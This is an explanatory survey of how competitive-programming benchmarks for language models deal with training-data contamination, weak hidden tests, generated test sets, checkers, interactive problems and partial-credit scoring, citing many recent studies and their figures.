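Old problems are the most likely to have appeared in a model's training data. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* tested models on some problems that had been public for about 15 years. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) also uses problems from before its models' training cut-offs, the dates at which their training data ends. It acknowledges that its scores therefore measure a mixture of retrieval and reasoning, but still treats the failures as informative. This is fair, because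 seeing a problem in training should rarely make a model worse at solving it. Old problems can therefore provide good evidence that a model is weak, but much poorer evidence that it is strong.

Another way to reduce the risk is to use less public sources. The 83 problems in *Idea First, Code Later* come from seven contests that the major platforms don't host, including regional ICPC contests and course examinations at the National University of Singapore. Some risk remains because some of the statements may still be online.

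### Comparing scores before and after the cut-off

The most common defence against contamination is to test a model only on problems published after its training cut-off. The cut-off also helps detect contamination, since a model that relied on memory should do worse on problems published after it than on earlier ones.

Jain and colleagues ran this test on LiveCodeBench in 2024. They recorded each problem's contest date and compared pass@1 month by month from May 2023. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, released in September 2023, did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August. Its base model's pass rate fell from about 60% on the May problems to about 0% on the September ones. GPT-4o's score dropped on LeetCode problems published from November 2023, the month of its stated cut-off.

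Harder problems in the later months are an unlikely cause of the drop, because GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no such change. Scores on AtCoder problems also stayed fairly level for all the models, which suggests that the leak was mainly of LeetCode material. The monthly samples were small, averaging about 18 LeetCode problems. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error would be about 12 points, so the test could detect a collapse like DeepSeek's but not a modest advantage from memorization.

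A before-and-after comparison is harder to interpret when the type of contest also changes. *AetherCode* reports separate scores for its 400 problems from 2024 and its 56 from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33.7% on the 2024 problems and 25.0% on the 2025 problems, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 22.0% to 8.0%. Other models also did worse on the 2025 problems, though o4-mini-high lost only about three points. Contamination could explain the drops, but the 2025 problems may also be harder, because they stop in May and so include none from ICPC's regional contests, which take place from September to November. ICPC's championships and World Finals mostly come later in the season.

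The same difficulty affects LiveOIBench. Zou and colleagues plotted the quarterly pass rates of four models from late 2022 to the second quarter of 2025. The scores fell in 2023, recovered during 2024, peaked around the end of that year and then fell again, with no sudden change at any model's training cut-off. The peak came after the cut-offs of three of the models, which is the opposite of what heavy contamination would produce. Stronger evidence against heavy contamination is that the four models' scores rose and fell together, although their cut-offs ranged from June 2024 to January 2025.

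Still, the contest calendar causes swings large enough to hide a moderate effect. The last drop is based on a single contest, the Baltic Olympiad of April 2025, which had about six problems. Most of LiveOIBench's problems were also older than the models it tested. GPT-5's cut-off was in late September 2024, and only 17 of the 72 contests took place later. Despite the benchmark's name, its headline result covers all 72.

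### Looking for signs of memory

Zou and colleagues also looked for contamination without using dates. They measured how predictable a text was to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, by averaging the probability that the model gave to each successive token. If the model had memorised a problem, the text should be unusually predictable and the model should do better on that problem. The correlation between predictability and score was −0.08 for official solutions and −0.02 for problem statements, and neither differed significantly from zero.

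This makes widespread memorisation less likely in that model, but the test is crude. Plain wording also makes a text predictable, so familiarity reflects wording as well as exposure. A few leaked problems among 403 would hardly affect the correlation. The model could also have learned from another contestant's program instead of the official one.

Their other test used Dolos, a tool for detecting plagiarism in student code, to compare accepted programs by GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast with the official solutions. On a scale where 1 means identical, the median similarity was 0.11 for GPT-5 and 0.12 for Grok, and no program reached 0.5. The models were therefore not copying the official code, but they could still have remembered the method. For example, one correct program for pair counting sorts the list and moves two markers towards each other, while another runs a separate search for each number.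 The two programs look different, but a person who had read either could write the other. *TRACER* (2026), a study of contamination in code models, makes the same point about correct solutions with little text in common.

### Near-duplicates

Developers of language models try to remove benchmark problems from their training data, usually by searching for shared strings of text. This misses problems that someone has retold in different words. For example, the pair-counting problem can be retold with almost none of the same words: "A shop has n items, and you have a voucher worth K. How many pairs of items can you buy?"

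In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for these "semantic duplicates", meaning training examples from which a model could learn to solve the test problem. They examined the public training data of the model Olmo 3, including all the data from its later training stages and 1% from the first. For each test problem, they found the texts closest in meaning and asked a language model to judge whether these were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the Codeforces problems in their test set, and easier problems were more likely to have one. Combined, the standard removal methods they tried caught only 10.87% of the duplicate pairs for Codeforces.

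Spiesberger and colleagues call the 75.9% figure a lower bound because they searched only part of the data and their judge missed some duplicates, but false alarms raise it. The judge examined up to 100 matches per problem in each of five datasets, and even a 1% rate of independent false alarms would give 63% of problems at least one false duplicate among 100 matches. In their check against human labels, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. They rechecked the flagged pairs with a stronger model, which should have removed many of these errors. False alarms have less effect on the share of Codeforces problems whose single closest match was a duplicate, which was 28.4%.

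It is also unclear how much such duplicates raise contest scores. Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of training on duplicates for MBPP, the older set of short Python tasks, but not for Codeforces. After training on rewritten versions of half the MBPP problems, the model gained 2 points on that half and 7 on the other. The gain can thus spread to problems with no duplicate in the training data, so excluding the duplicated problems from a score may not remove the advantage.

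Benchmark builders can also reword the test problems to make it harder for a model to recognise a statement it has seen. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) does this with LiveCodeBench problems, keeping each task and its valid solutions the same. Rewording doesn't help if the model has learned the solution from a different statement of the same task.

### New problems and what they can't guarantee

The strictest defence is to run the model before anyone has published a solution. Zheng and colleagues collect problems while contests are in progress, before accepted programs, explanations or discussions appear online. Collecting problems early protects the benchmark only if the model also runs at that point or has an earlier training cut-off, because a later model's training data may include the solutions. A model with web access could look up a published solution regardless of its cut-off.

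Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a results page updated on 29 October 2026, combines several of these defences. It tests models on three years of the olympiad and blocks access to the public internet. According to Vals AI, the 2026 problems came out only after the models on the board had been trained, so a much lower score on them than on the older problems would be a warning sign that a model had seen the older ones. Many of the models do score lowest on the 2026 set. But each year has only six problems, so each is worth nearly 17 points of that year's score, and one unusually hard problem could account for the difference. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 100% on the 2026 set. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra must have done the same, since its average over the three years is also 100%. Access to the published 2026 problems can't explain these two results.

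This reasoning depends on knowing the model's training cut-off, which developers don't always publish. When it is missing, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date instead. This is cautious, but it discards problems published between the two dates, which are often the only new ones available when a model comes out.

New problems usually have something in common with earlier ones. *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (2024) notes that USACO sometimes reuses the setting of an earlier problem, although the required algorithms differ greatly. In one experiment, models received other olympiad problems and their solutions as help. Of the problems they solved only with this help, a third came with an earlier problem in the same setting, and the rest came with entirely separate problems. This suggests that methods carry over between problems that look unrelated. Human contestants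 also rely on known methods, so this isn't contamination in the usual sense, but it means that a model may be able to solve an unseen problem using ideas it has already seen.

Finally, the fresher a benchmark's problems have to be, the fewer it can include. LiveOIBench gathered about 14 problems a month over the period it covers, and Zou and colleagues plan to update it every three to six months. Three months of new contests would supply about 42 problems. At a pass rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval would extend 15 percentage points either way, too wide to separate most strong models. Codeforces produces problems much faster, and CodeElo collected 387 from six months of its contests. But those six months ended in November 2024, and none of the six benchmarks in the table, as first published, contains problems from later than mid-2025, so a model with a 2026 training cut-off could have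 been trained on all of them.

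## Hidden tests and what happens when they are weak

A benchmark counts a problem as solved when a program passes all the tests, even if the program is incorrect. If the tests for the pair-counting problem contained only short lists, the program that tries every pair and the one that keeps its count in a 32-bit variable would both pass and raise the model's score.

Good tests are hard to get because the sites with the most problems keep theirs secret. *VeriContest* (2026) notes that neither LeetCode nor Codeforces releases its hidden tests. Codeforces displays some test data, but *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes an early contest-solving model from DeepMind, reports that the site cuts off tests longer than about 400 characters. A full-size pair-counting input has 200,000 numbers, and only about 40 fit within that limit. Tests collected from the site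 are therefore complete only for short lists, and slow programs pass those tests.

### Where benchmarks get their tests

Some contests publish their tests. OJBench uses official tests from NOI and ICPC, averaging about 17 per NOI problem and 64 per ICPC problem. This approach only works for contests that publish their tests, and even they may withhold other parts of the judging system. USACO releases its problem statements, tests and official solutions, but not its validators or checkers. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 39 USACO problems, for which experienced competitive programmers wrote a validator for every problem and a checker for the six that allow several valid outputs.

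Benchmark builders can also use the secret tests without seeing them. For CodeElo, Quan and colleagues wrote a bot that submits each program to Codeforces and reads the verdict, so Codeforces judges a model's programs with the same tests, checkers and machines it uses for human contestants. LiveCodeBench Pro also relies on the Codeforces judge, according to *AetherCode*.

The drawback is that testing depends on someone else's website. CodeElo allows eight submissions for each of its 387 problems, or up to 3,096 per model and about 100,000 for the 33 models in the paper. *AetherCode* objects that Codeforces forbids crawlers on its judging interface and limits how often anyone can submit. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, argue that automated testing on public judges is impermissible because it slows the service for human contestants. Quan and colleagues held back their submission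 software until they could ask Codeforces for permission, which makes their results harder for others to repeat.

The remaining option is to generate new tests, which researchers can then run offline as often as they like. This can be cheap. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) spent an average of $0.23 per problem, or about $6,000 in all, to have GPT-4o write tests for the 26,600 problems in HardTests. *AetherCode* took a more expensive approach, recruiting 67 competitive programmers to strengthen its generated tests. But generated tests can be wrong in ways that official ones rarely are, and most of the work goes into preventing these errors.

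### Generating a test set

CodeContests, the dataset behind AlphaCode, includes new tests made by randomly altering existing inputs. In more recent methods, a language model writes programs that produce the tests.

The process needs a validator, which rejects illegal inputs. For pair counting, it should reject a list of 200,001 numbers, a list with one number missing and a list that contains a zero, but accept a list with a single number. In AutoCode, the system built by Zhou and colleagues, a language model writes 10 legal sample inputs and 30 nearly legal ones. It then writes three validators, and the system keeps the one that classifies the most samples correctly. Since the same model writes the samples and the validators, a misreading of the problem statement could affect both.

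Some conditions are hard for any validator to check. Shi and colleagues give the example of a problem which guarantees that a network has a route visiting each point exactly once. Finding such a route can be harder than solving the problem. In their project, people had to write or repair the validator or checker in fewer than 5% of cases.

For HardTests, the language model next writes ten small inputs directly, then a generator, which is a program that produces 20 random inputs within the permitted ranges. If the answers fall into categories such as "yes" and "no", the model instead writes a separate generator for each category so that the tests don't all have the same answer. Finally, it describes some wrong or slow solutions and writes generators meant to make them fail.

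Random inputs can easily miss such solutions. Suppose a pair-counting program sorts the list with a method that always splits it at the first element. The method is fast on a shuffled list but very slow on one already in order, and a random generator will almost never produce a long sorted list. He and colleagues give a similar example with trees, which are branching networks. Random trees tend to be shallow, so a slow way of adding up distances to the root looks fast until someone tries a tree that is one long chain.

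In their experiments on programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model from Alibaba, 42% of the programs that passed the ten small inputs were correct. Adding the random and category-based inputs raised this to 65%, and adding the targeted ones raised it to 79%. The share of correct programs that passed fell only slightly, from 92.3% to 91.7%.

Each input also needs a correct output. He and colleagues run up to eight accepted human programs and keep the outputs on which two of them agree, provided those two agree on more than 90% of the inputs. CodeContests ran 30 correct programs on each altered input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. This filter removes many bad tests, but it can also remove good ones. If one of the 30 programs has a bug that the official tests missed, an input that exposes the bug will make the programs disagree, and the dataset will lose a test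 that could catch the same bug in other programs.

*VeriContest* takes its outputs from formally verified programs, which means a computer has checked a proof that each program meets a precise specification. But the specification can also be wrong. Answers to one LeetCode problem must be −1 or non-negative, yet its original specification accepted −9 and −8 until a check with deliberately wrong outputs exposed the error.

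The last step is to try the tests on programs already known to be right or wrong. This is a better measure of their quality than the number of tests, because many tests may check much the same thing. It is also better than code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. For example, the three-number sample for pair counting runs every line of the program that tries every pair, but it doesn't show that the program is too slow.

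### How well models find bugs

Models can also be evaluated on how well they write tests. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) does this with TestCase-Eval, a benchmark of 500 Codeforces problems with 200 incorrect human-written programs for each. In one task, a model sees only the problem and writes up to 20 inputs. The best model, Qwen3-32B, caused 95.7% of the incorrect programs to fail with its 20 inputs, close to the human experts' 97.2%.

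In the other task, the model sees one wrong program and has a single attempt to break it. Qwen3-32B succeeded 43.8% of the time and the experts 93.3%. There were only two experts, working on 20 problems, but such a small sample can't explain so wide a gap. Qwen3-32B broke 52% of the programs that gave wrong answers and only 21% of those that were too slow.

Newer models are much better at this. In tests by Deng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 broke 94.5% of the wrong programs for USACO's two easier divisions and 87.6% of those for the harder ones. It broke only 67% of 1,046 wrong programs from the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese site. Those programs had passed the site's standard tests before a community member found an input that broke them.

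### How test errors change a score

Tests can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong program that they accept, and a false negative is a correct program that they reject. A program that gives the right answers too slowly counts as wrong here. Let p be the share of a model's programs that are correct, fp the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and fn the share of correct programs that they reject. The model's score is then

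$$\text{observed pass rate} = p(1-fn) + (1-p)\,fp.$$

Suppose 40% of a model's programs are correct, and the tests pass 10% of wrong programs and reject 2% of correct ones. Correct programs then add 39.2 percentage points to the score (0.40 × 0.98) and wrong ones add 6 (0.60 × 0.10), so the model scores 45.2% instead of 40%.

Researchers often describe tests by their precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the tests accept:

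$$\text{precision} = \frac{p(1-fn)}{p(1-fn)+(1-p)\,fp}, \qquad \text{recall} = 1-fn.$$

In the example, precision is 0.392/0.452, or about 87%, and recall is 98%.

The same tests distort different models' scores by different amounts, with false positives mattering most for weak models and false negatives for strong ones. At these error rates, a model with a true pass rate of 5% would score 14.4%, almost three times its true rate, while a model with a true rate of 95% would score slightly too low, at 93.6%. The two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of about 83%.

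Test errors also shrink the gap between two models if both have the same fp and fn. A second model with a true rate of 50% would score 54.0%, so its lead over the model at 40% would fall from 10 points to 8.8. But if one model writes more slow programs and the tests rarely catch those, the order of the models could change.

Precision depends on p as well as on the tests. With the same tests, precision would be about 34% for the weak model and above 99% for the strong one, so comparing the precision of two test sets is fair only if both judge the same programs.

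### Measured error rates

The best-known figures are for CodeContests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* reports that adding tests and removing poorly tested problems cut the dataset's false positive rate from 62% to 4%, but this rate counts only wrong answers. Quan and colleagues, citing AlphaCode's website, report that among programs that passed all the CodeContests tests, about 4% gave wrong answers on fuller tests and about 42% ran out of time. Only about 54% of the accepted programs were therefore correct. A model that scored 30% on such tests would have a true pass rate of about 16%, or a little more if the tests also rejected some of its correct programs. The 46% that He and colleagues give for slow programs alone is probably the total of the two errors.

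For OJBench, Wang and colleagues scored the same models with increasing numbers of official tests, and every model's score fell. Adding tests can never raise a score, because a program has to pass every test. The drop shows that small subsets of the official tests accept wrong programs, even from strong models such as o4-mini, but it doesn't show that the full set catches all of them.

He et al. compared HardTests with CodeContests and with TACO, a dataset for which a language model wrote test inputs directly. They used official verdicts to decide which programs were correct. The table gives precision and then recall, as percentages averaged over difficulty levels.

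| Source of programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0 / 79.0 | 51.6 / 86.0 | 79.2 / 91.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 / 75.4 | 84.7 / 89.0 | 93.2 / 96.5 |
| Human contestants | 81.5 / 80.8 | 77.9 / 86.3 | 79.1 / 93.0 |

HardTests has the best recall in every row and the best precision on the models' programs. On the hardest problems, its precision for the Qwen model was 56%, compared with 18% for TACO. Still, 44% of the programs it accepted there were wrong, partly because the small model rarely solved such problems, so there were few correct programs to accept.

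Other researchers have measured the same test sets and found very different error rates. Zhou and colleagues used 195,988 human-written programs for 7,538 problems, and half of the programs were correct. Shi and colleagues used 2,000 problems, but their figures below cover only the 1,000 with a single right answer. All figures below are percentages. CodeContests+ is a rebuild of CodeContests that replaced all the original tests with generator and validator programs (*CodeContests+*, 2025).

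| Test set | Legal inputs | fn, Zhou and colleagues | fn, Shi and colleagues | fp, Zhou and colleagues | fp, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.4 | 46.3 | 1.0 | 7.7 | 23.7 |
| TACO | 81.8 | 26.9 | 3.5 | 11.5 | 16.3 |
| HardTests | 97.3 | 25.8 | 1.7 | 12.1 | 20.8 |
| CodeContests+ | 99.7 | 31.6 | 4.0 | 8.6 | 14.3 |

Some of the disagreement comes from illegal inputs, which Shi and colleagues removed before measuring the error rates. An illegal input can make any program fail, correct or wrong, so removing such inputs should lower fn and raise fp. This would explain why CodeContests, which has the most illegal inputs, goes from the lowest fp of the four to the highest.

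Illegal inputs can't fully explain the difference, because CodeContests+ has hardly any and its two false-negative figures still differ by a factor of eight. Problems with several valid answers may explain some of it. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that 35 of the 122 CodeContests test problems with Python solutions rejected at least one supposedly correct program, and named multiple valid answers as one cause and malformed inputs as another. Shi and colleagues also copied the official Codeforces compiler setup, which may have prevented other failures. Whatever the causes, a published error rate for a test set depends heavily on how the researchers ran it.

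AutoCode did better than all four in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, agreeing with the official verdict on 91.1% of programs, with an fp of 3.7% and an fn of 14.1%. The best of the others, HardTests, agreed on 81.0%. False negatives would still lower a strong model's score. If the tests misjudged its programs at the same rates as the human ones, a model with a true pass rate of 90% would score about 78% on AutoCode's tests and 68% on those of HardTests.

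On a newer set of 720 Codeforces problems, AutoCode agreed with the judge on 98.7% of programs, and both error rates were close to 1%. The paper's abstract compares this result with less than 81% for HardTests, which overstates the advantage. In the like-for-like comparison, AutoCode scored 91.1% and HardTests 81.0%. Zhou and colleagues couldn't run the rival methods on the newer problems, and for that set they used programs written by language models and tests generated with a newer model, GPT-5.

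### What stronger tests do to current models

False positives still affect the scores of fairly recent models, though less than one might expect from the early CodeContests figures. Shi and colleagues built an agent that searches for inputs that make a particular program fail, then used those inputs to re-evaluate models.

| Model | Original pass@1 (%) | With stronger tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3 | 81.6 |
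| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 78.6 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 78.4 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 61.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 51.0 | 47.5 |

The weakest model lost the most, as the formula predicts. If the new tests rejected only wrong programs, the original tests had accepted between 5% and 9% of each model's wrong programs. Shi and colleagues point out that GPT-5 Mini overtook Gemini 3.0 Flash, but the two models were only 0.2 points apart both before and after, a difference that could easily be chance.

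### The claim of zero false positives

Quan and colleagues say that CodeElo has zero false positives because Codeforces delivers the verdicts. This is true by definition if "correct" means "accepted by Codeforces", but Codeforces can accept a flawed program. Its verdicts may still be the right standard for comparing models with human contestants, because the same flawed program would also have been accepted from a person.

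Official tests do miss errors. Deng and colleagues describe two programs that passed the official USACO tests but failed on new legal inputs, one because it was too slow and the other because it gave a wrong answer. In their comparison table, Quan and colleagues also credit an earlier USACO benchmark with zero false positives. The 1,046 programs from the Universal Online Judge are further evidence, since they all passed the site's standard tests before someone broke them. Codeforces hacks work the same way, and *Codehacks* (2025) collects successful ones.

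Zheng and colleagues describe the vetting behind the contests in LiveCodeBench Pro more cautiously. A coordinator and at least two expert testers try to break the tests until every known faulty program fails them. A program that passes all the tests can still have a fault that nobody thought of, and a single legal input that exposes it would prove the program wrong.

Errors in official verdicts also affect the measurements in the previous sections, nearly all of which treat those verdicts as the truth. If a new test exposes a bug that the official tests missed, the program's rejection counts as a false negative. When Shi and colleagues added their own tests to CodeContests+ for problems with a single right answer, the share of officially correct programs that passed fell from 96.0% to 95.9%. They attribute the fall to hidden bugs in accepted programs, which is plausible because experts checked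 a random sample of 600 of the new inputs and found them all legal.

### Human programs and model programs

*AetherCode* set a stricter standard than earlier benchmarks. It collected more than 30,000 human programs, with at least 5 correct and 20 wrong ones for each problem, and improved the tests until they classified every program correctly. But its experts wrote tests specifically to break those wrong programs, so this perfect record is much weaker evidence of how the tests would classify new programs. Even if a problem's tests had rejected 20 new wrong programs chosen at random, their true false positive rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

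The paper acknowledges that a perfect record may not be enough where there are fewer than 50 wrong programs, and a second team reviewed the tests for every problem. Each reviewer had at least three ICPC gold medals and two years of experience setting problems. Their review makes the tests more trustworthy than a perfect record alone would, but it doesn't provide an error rate.

Models may also make different mistakes from people. In He and colleagues' data, running out of time accounted for 14.9% of wrong human programs and 30.0% of wrong programs by three language models. Weak tests are especially likely to miss slow programs. In the precision table above, TACO's precision is slightly higher than HardTests' on human programs but 18 points lower on programs by the small Qwen model. The human programs were for a different selection of problems, so the comparison isn't exact, but someone choosing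 between the two by their precision on human programs would have picked TACO, which works much worse for the Qwen model.

Tests don't always accept wrong programs more often when a model wrote them. AutoCode's false positive rate was 1.3% on model programs and 3.7% on human ones, although the problems were also different. The safest check is to submit a sample of the evaluated models' accepted programs to the official judge, or to have someone try to break them.

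### Writing new problems along with their tests

A language model that can write reliable tests might also be able to write new problems, which would give benchmark builders a supply whose exact solutions have never appeared online. Zhou and colleagues tried this with AutoCode. The model starts from a Codeforces problem with a difficulty rating below 2200 and adds, removes or changes some of its conditions. It then writes a fast solution and a simple brute-force one.

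The brute-force program is slow but much less likely to be wrong, so the system uses it to check the fast one. For a new version of pair counting, the brute-force program might try every pair in thousands of short lists, and the system would compare its counts with the fast program's. This check raised the share of problems with a correct reference solution from 86% to 94%. The brute-force program runs out of time on some large inputs, so mistakes that appear only there are harder to catch.

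Quality was a bigger limitation than correctness. Human experts judged 61.6% of the generated problems good enough for training models, but only 3.2% good enough for a contest at the level of ICPC or IOI. The models mostly combined familiar techniques instead of finding new ideas. They also judged their own problems poorly. Ratings by OpenAI's o3 correlated with the experts' at 0.07 for quality and 0.11 for novelty, while the experts' quality ratings correlated with one another at 0.71.

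About 4% of the problems were solvable, but not by the model that wrote them. A benchmark could use these problems to test even that model. But they would still resemble the Codeforces problems they came from, so a model trained on the originals might have an advantage.

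## Verdicts, checkers and partial credit

After the hidden tests have run, the judge turns the results into a verdict. Most benchmarks give credit only for "accepted", but the other verdicts give some idea of why a program failed. The table lists the main verdicts, each with a program that would receive it on the pair-counting problem.

| Verdict | What happened | Pair-counting program |
|---|---|---|
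| Accepted | Every output is right and within the limits | Sorts the list, counts with two markers and keeps the total in a 64-bit variable |
| Wrong answer | The program ends normally but prints a wrong output | Does the same with a 32-bit total. If all 19,999,900,000 pairs qualify, it typically prints −1,474,936,480 |
| Time limit exceeded | The program is still running when its time is up | Tries every pair |
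| Memory limit exceeded | The program needs more memory than the problem allows | Stores the sum of every pair before counting, which takes 160 GB for a full-size list |
| Runtime error | The program crashes | A Python program that begins by adding the first two numbers, and crashes when n = 1 |
| Compile error | The judge can't turn the text into a runnable program | A C++ program with a missing semicolon |

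Some programs break more than one rule. The program that stores every sum would also be too slow, but it fills its 256 MB of memory after about 32 million sums, well before the two seconds are up. The judge therefore reports that it exceeded the memory limit.

### From many test results to one verdict

A program runs on dozens of tests but usually gets one verdict. Codeforces stops at the first failed test and reports that failure. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, the June 2026 study of 315 Codeforces problems, instead records the program's worst result across all tests. It ranks compile errors as worst, followed by runtime errors, exceeded time limits and wrong answers.

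The same program can get different verdicts under the two rules. Suppose a program tries every pair and counts sums below K when it should count sums of at most K. It passes test 1, where no pair adds up to exactly K. On test 2 one pair does, and the program prints a wrong count. On test 3, with 200,000 numbers, it runs out of time. Codeforces would report a wrong answer, and the June study would record an exceeded time limit. If tests 2 and 3 were swapped, Codeforces would also report an exceeded time limit. The program fails under either rule, so the choice of rule affects failure statistics but not pass rates.

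Researchers can also count every failed test separately. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) did this for 1,348,290 test results. On problems with known efficient methods, wrong answers made up 46.6% of the failures and runtime errors 23.2%. On NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast, runtime errors were the most common failure, at 44.1%. These shares don't show how many programs crashed, because a single program can fail many tests. If a problem has 50 tests, a program that imports a missing module crashes on all 50, while one that mishandles n = 1 may fail only one.

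### How a checker works

Quan and colleagues give an example of a Codeforces problem that needs a checker. The program receives a short string and must copy the letter at one position to any position, exactly once. The result should have as few distinct rearrangements as possible. The string "abc" has six equally good results: aac, aba, abb, acc, bbc and cbc. Each has three rearrangements, while "abc" has six.

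If the benchmark stores "abb" and compares text, it rejects the other five. A test can contain up to 500 such strings, and a program fails the whole test if one line differs from the stored output. Yang and colleagues found that 439 of the 500 Codeforces problems in TestCase-Eval also put several cases into each test.

A checker for this problem reads the input, the program's output and a reference output. For each string it would then:

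1. confirm that the output has the right length and contains only lowercase letters;
2. confirm that it differs from the input in at most one position, and that the letter now in that position occurs in the input;
3. count the distinct rearrangements of the program's output and of the reference output;
4. accept the output if the two counts are equal.

A checker like this is easy to get slightly wrong. Without step 2, it would accept "xyy" for "abc", because "xyy" also has three rearrangements. A checker that required a visible change would reject "aaa" for the input "aaa", although no other result is possible. Shi and colleagues look for both checkers that are too permissive and checkers that are too strict. When a language model wrote the checkers for *CodeContests+*, most mistakes occurred on problems with several valid answers, and the checkers rejected right answers more often than they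 accepted wrong ones.

Zhou and colleagues choose AutoCode's checkers much as they choose its validators, except that each of the 40 test cases contains an input, a plausible output, and the verdict that output should get.

Some problems with only one right answer need a checker too. If the answer is one third, 0.333333 and 0.33333333 differ as text but may both be accurate enough. *ScaleBox* (2026), a system for running such tests at scale, first compares the program's output with the reference output as text and runs the slower checker only if they differ. This shortcut is safe as long as the reference output is right.

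Quan and colleagues estimate that about 30% of Codeforces problems need a checker. They sampled only 100 problems at random, so the true share could be between about 22% and 40%. At 30%, a model that solved every problem would score 70% under exact comparison if its answers to the problems that need a checker never matched the stored ones.

### Programs that question the judge

In an interactive problem, the judge withholds part of the input, and the submitted program has to send queries to get it. A program on the judge's side, called an interactor, responds to the queries. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the k-th zero in a hidden list of zeros and ones, where the submitted program can query the sum of any stretch of the list.

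Suppose the hidden list is 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 and the program must find the position of the third zero by asking for sums. Positions 1 to 4 add up to 2, so they contain two zeros and the third comes later. Positions 5 and 6 add up to 1, so one of them is the third zero. Position 5 is 0, so the answer is 5. Halving the search this way takes three questions for eight positions and about 20 for a million, whereas asking about one position at a time could take a million. Interactive problems therefore set a query budget, the maximum number of questions a program may ask.

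The exchange with the interactor creates new ways to fail. A program may send a badly formed question, exceed the query budget, or fail to flush its output buffer, so that it waits for a reply while the interactor is still waiting for the question. Where the problem statement allows it, the interactor can be adaptive. It then doesn't fix the hidden data in advance and may give any reply consistent with its earlier ones, so a program can't beat it with a lucky guess.

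Most contest benchmarks have few interactive problems. By Li and colleagues' count, CodeElo has 17 and LiveCodeBench Pro has 21. Their own benchmark, InteractBench, has 322, of which 220 come from Codeforces. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview drafted its test generators and interactors. Li and colleagues kept an interactor only if it matched the official verdicts on 15 accepted and 15 rejected human programs and also rejected 15 programs they had deliberately damaged. Human experts had to intervene on 31 problems.

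They then tested 16 model configurations, with ten C++ programs per problem. The table gives, in percent, pass@1 for four of them and the main types of failure as shares of each model's failed programs.

| Model | pass@1 | Wrong answer | Protocol broken | Query budget exceeded | Idle | Compile error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 55.4 | 62.4 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.2 | 61.2 | 15.8 | 10.1 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
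| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4 | 42.4 | 10.5 | 3.1 | 40.1 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9 | 50.5 | 12.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 | 20.1 |

On the hard problems, Gemini scored 36.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 34.0%, and no other model scored above 10.4%. These models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do much better. The published percentages fit a set of 298 problems better than the full 322, so they seem to exclude the 24 IOI problems.

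The two leading models also drafted the interactors. If one of them misread a problem the same way when drafting the interactor and when solving the problem, the interactor could accept its wrong program. The human programs with official verdicts should catch most such cases, and a lead of more than 20 points over the next model is too large for these errors to explain.

GPT-OSS-120B's failures are the most informative in the table. Four in ten were idle verdicts, which a pass rate alone would not distinguish from other failures. After reading sample programs, Li and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes mistook an interactive problem for an ordinary one, so its program never queried the judge.

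Li and colleagues also gave five model configurations the hidden data at the start for 150 of the problems. The pass rate rose from 51.1% to 76.7% for GPT-5.2 and from 31.3% to 56.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning. They conclude that missing information is a separate source of difficulty. But revealing the data can also remove the problem's main idea. Given the whole list, a simple loop finds the third zero without halving. So the gap includes the difficulty of devising a good questioning strategy, which is ordinary algorithm design, as well as the difficulty of managing the exchange.

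### All or nothing, or points for parts

Most benchmarks use ICPC's all-or-nothing judging instead of IOI's subtask scoring. Suppose the IOI version of pair counting from earlier, which gives 30 points for lists of up to 2,000 numbers, also gives 40 for full-size lists whose answer fits in 32 bits and 30 for everything else. The program that tries every pair would earn only the first 30 points, and the fast program with a 32-bit total would earn 70. All-or-nothing judging would give both zero, even though the fast program needs only one word changed while the other uses a method that can't work at full size.

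Partial credit can reverse a ranking. If model A solves two of six IOI problems completely and gets nothing on the rest, it has 200 points. If model B gets 60 points on every problem, it has 360 points and ranks higher, even though it hasn't fully solved any problem. Its score is just below the 2026 gold threshold of 361.12.

*Humanity's Last Code Exam* counted any score below 100 points on an IOI problem as a failure. OpenAI's o4-mini got a pass@1 of 6.48% on the IOI problems, against 25.21% on ICPC World Finals problems. The paper suggests the gap arose because models had trained mostly on programs that read and print text, whereas IOI problems ask for functions. The scoring rule is at least as plausible a cause, since IOI designs its problems so that contestants can earn points for partial solutions.

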